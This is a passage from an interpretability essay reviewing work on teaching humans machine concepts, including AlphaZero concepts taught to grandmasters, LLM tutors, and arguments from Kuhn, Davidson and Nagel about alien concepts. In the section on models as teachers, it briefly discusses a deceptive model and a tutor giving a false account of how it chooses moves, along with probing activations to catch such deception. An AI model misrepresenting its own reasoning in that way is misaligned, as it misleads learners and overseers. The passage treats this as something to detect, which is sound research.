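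Neologisms did better than examples on a concept that is harder to put into words. Hewitt and colleagues trained a token for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it assigns to a reference answer. The token succeeded on 67 percent of questions, compared with 28 percent for a prompt containing five examples. For short answers, the examples did better, with 92 percent compared with 74 percent for the token. Higher probability under Gemini is closer to a machine concept than short length is, but the researchers still chose it and could compute it.

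The earlier paper by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim came closest to creating a word that people could learn something from. They had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a new token on the difference between the best and the worst. When prompts used the token to ask for extremely "good" answers, Gemma wrote effusively and its answers averaged 3.8 out of 5. Answers to prompts asking for the opposite averaged 3.2 and could be refusals. This shows readers that Gemma gives refusals low scores, but they could have learned that by reading the scored answers. None of these experiments tested whether a new word helps people learn a concept they didn't have.

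### Finding chess concepts that people lack

The best evidence that people can learn machine concepts is still the experiment that taught AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters without using new words. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers found and taught the concepts.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. To find a concept, Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with weaker lines it had considered. If **z**⁺ₜ and **z**⁻ₜ are the activations after move *t* of the better and the weaker line, they looked for a vector **v** that solves

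$$\min_{\mathbf v}\ \lVert\mathbf v\rVert_1 \quad\text{with}\quad \mathbf v^{\top}\mathbf z_t^{+}\ \ge\ \mathbf v^{\top}\mathbf z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every } t.$$

The conditions require the concept to be at least as strong throughout the better line as in the worse one. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries keeps most of them at zero, so the vector contains little irrelevant information. The zero vector also meets the conditions as printed, so the search needs another rule to exclude it. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality.

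"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" looked for complex ideas in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed on the best move. Most of the resulting vectors still represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the paper used two filters to remove them.

Schut and colleagues first filtered the concepts by teachability. For each concept, they collected example positions and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 percent of the best moves in those positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. The filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts, mainly because no suitable student existed.

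The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's own games and grandmasters' games through its network and extracted the main directions in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from *k* of these directions. With **u** for the directions from human games and **w** for those from AlphaZero's, the novelty score is

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert \mathbf v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\mathbf u_i\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert \mathbf v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\mathbf w_i\Big\rVert^2 .$$

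A positive score means that AlphaZero's games account for the concept better. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed another 27.1 percent. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

A novel concept in this sense is unusual in AlphaZero's representations of human games. Grandmasters might already know the idea but seldom get to use it, or they might reject it as too risky against a human opponent.

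### Teaching four grandmasters

All four participants were current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They saw no names or descriptions of the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
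|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of correct solutions rose from 25 to 47 percent. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, these results, which add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The p-value would then be about 0.02 at best, so the gain is still unlikely to be pure chance.

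It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. The study had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions for other concepts. The players may have just got used to looking for counterintuitive moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, though they think such experienced players are less prone to this. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and each player worked on different concepts. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and want a larger one.

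In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move that weakens the opponent's king. It then retreats the bishop to the square the grandmaster had originally chosen. Later it gives up its queen for two less valuable pieces, which works only because the king is weakened. Chess players know both provocation and sacrifice, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. On puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster's score went from zero out of four to two out of four.

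Schut and colleagues say they can't identify exactly what this puzzle has in common with others for the same concept. The grandmaster may therefore have learned something that nobody had described, which suggests that people can learn a machine concept without a word for it. A word might still help them discuss it, pass it on or notice that two of them had learned different things.

### Models as teachers

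The grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero why it rejected their own moves. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models teach people through dialogue. The model would track what the learner knows and offer explanations without being asked, and the learner would gradually come to understand how the model works. In the paper's hypothetical example, a chess tutor finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positions. It introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", designs puzzles for it and answers the player's questions.

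Kim and colleagues accept that the method depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour, so they recommend inspecting a model's internals directly where safety is critical. They also suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while changing its activations, since a deceptive model might then contradict itself.

Such a tutor would be hard to test, because each learner's questions change the lesson. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that a fluent explanation may not match the computation behind the answer. A chess tutor could therefore improve a player's game while giving a false account of how it chooses its own moves, so a trial should test the player on new positions and separately check the explanation against the model.

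Recent work supplies parts of such a tutor. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) presents QUEEN, a model that does both. Press and Golubev asked 15 titled chess players to compare explanations based on their motif libraries with explanations from the same models without a library. The players preferred the library versions in 60 percent of 232 choices, but the 95 percent confidence interval, 48 to 71 percent, includes 50 percent, or no preference. The players judged which explanation was better, not whether it improved their play.

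There is some evidence that people have learned from machines on a larger scale. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), citing a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, reports that human Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared, by breaking away from traditional strategies. This doesn't show how much of what they learned was general concepts rather than particular good moves.

### Alien concepts and explanatory optimism

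All these methods assume that people can learn the concepts that matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a machine concept *alien* if it affects what the model does but is fundamentally incomprehensible to people. Their *principle of explanatory optimism* is that such concepts are neither common nor important. In the strong version, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", given enough time and good tools. In the weak version, they can understand most of it.

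Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer this as a conjecture and give no arguments for it. They also leave the complexity class undefined. If researchers defined it as whatever people can understand, the strong version would be true by definition.

They compare the principle to the universality of computers, meaning that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. People can likewise follow a network's arithmetic with pencil and paper. If a network performs 10 billion multiplications for each answer, a person doing one a second would need about 317 years to work through them. But someone who finished the calculation might still not know why the answer was right, so being able to simulate a system doesn't guarantee understanding it.

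Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that their field will fail unless at least the weak version is true. That is too pessimistic if the goal is limited. An auditor who understood only the features involved in deception could still make good use of them.

Whether models learn concepts that people lack may also depend on the subject. The undated essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that alien concepts are unlikely for everyday objects, because there may be no better way to recognise dogs than by the properties people already use. It predicts them in specialised activities and in theoretical physics and mathematics, where people's own concepts have changed repeatedly. These guesses are reasonable, but the essay reports no experiments to support them.

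### Learning what nobody can translate

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat alien concepts as both untranslatable and incomprehensible, but the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn gave a reason to treat these as separate properties. In "Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability" (1983), Kuhn distinguished translating a language from learning it. A translator has to find an equivalent in an existing language, while a learner can acquire a new term by seeing how people use it, even if their first language has no equivalent.

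Kuhn's main example is phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials released. No modern term means the same. "Dephlogisticated air" sometimes referred to oxygen and sometimes to air enriched with oxygen, so a translator would have to keep switching between phrases, and the translation would not show why the chemists used one term for both. Historians can still learn to use "phlogiston" as those chemists did, but they have to learn it together with related terms such as "principle" and "element", because the meaning of each depends on the others.

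So people may still be able to learn a feature that a mapper can't find words for. The grandmasters' progress fits this view. Kuhn's point about related terms also suggests teaching some features as a group, such as those that represent the year 1987 only in combination. But Kuhn's examples all involve people learning from others with similar senses and memories, so they don't show that people can learn a concept that depends on thousands of faint details at once.

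Donald Davidson's "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) argues against the possibility of wholly untranslatable schemes. Davidson assumes that having a conceptual scheme goes with having a language. A wholly alien scheme would then be a language whose sentences are largely true, although we can't translate any of them. But we understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true through statements such as this:

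> "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

The second half translates the first. We couldn't write such statements without a translation, so Davidson concludes that we can't make sense of a language that is true but untranslatable.

Davidson also questions partial failures of translation. To interpret speakers at all, we have to assume that they are right about most things. When they say something odd, we can often attribute it either to a false belief or to a different concept, and the evidence may not decide between the two. People who match model features to human concepts have a similar problem. If a feature that usually responds to striped bellies is also active on a spotted one, the activation may be a mistake about stripes or a correct response to a broader category.

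Davidson's argument makes it doubtful that we could ever have grounds for attributing a complete set of alien concepts to a system. It doesn't rule out a few alien concepts in a model that shares most of ours, and language models trained on human writing share plenty with us. The argument is also about languages, whereas features are not sentences and are neither true nor false. Researchers can test whether a feature affects a model's answer by switching it off, without translating anything. Davidson could reply that a feature can affect the answer without being a concept.

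Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that what exists may exceed what we can conceive. Some people will never be able to understand Gödel's theorem, but they would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing to understand. Other beings could likewise understand things that we never could. This argument makes it conceivable that there are concepts humans can't grasp, but it doesn't show that any current model has them.

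Experiments can't easily prove that a concept is alien, because people may fail to learn it due to poor examples, poor teaching or too little time. A mapper who can't teach a feature to anyone should record the failure as they would an unsuccessful search for a term, stating who tried to learn the feature, from which examples and for how long.
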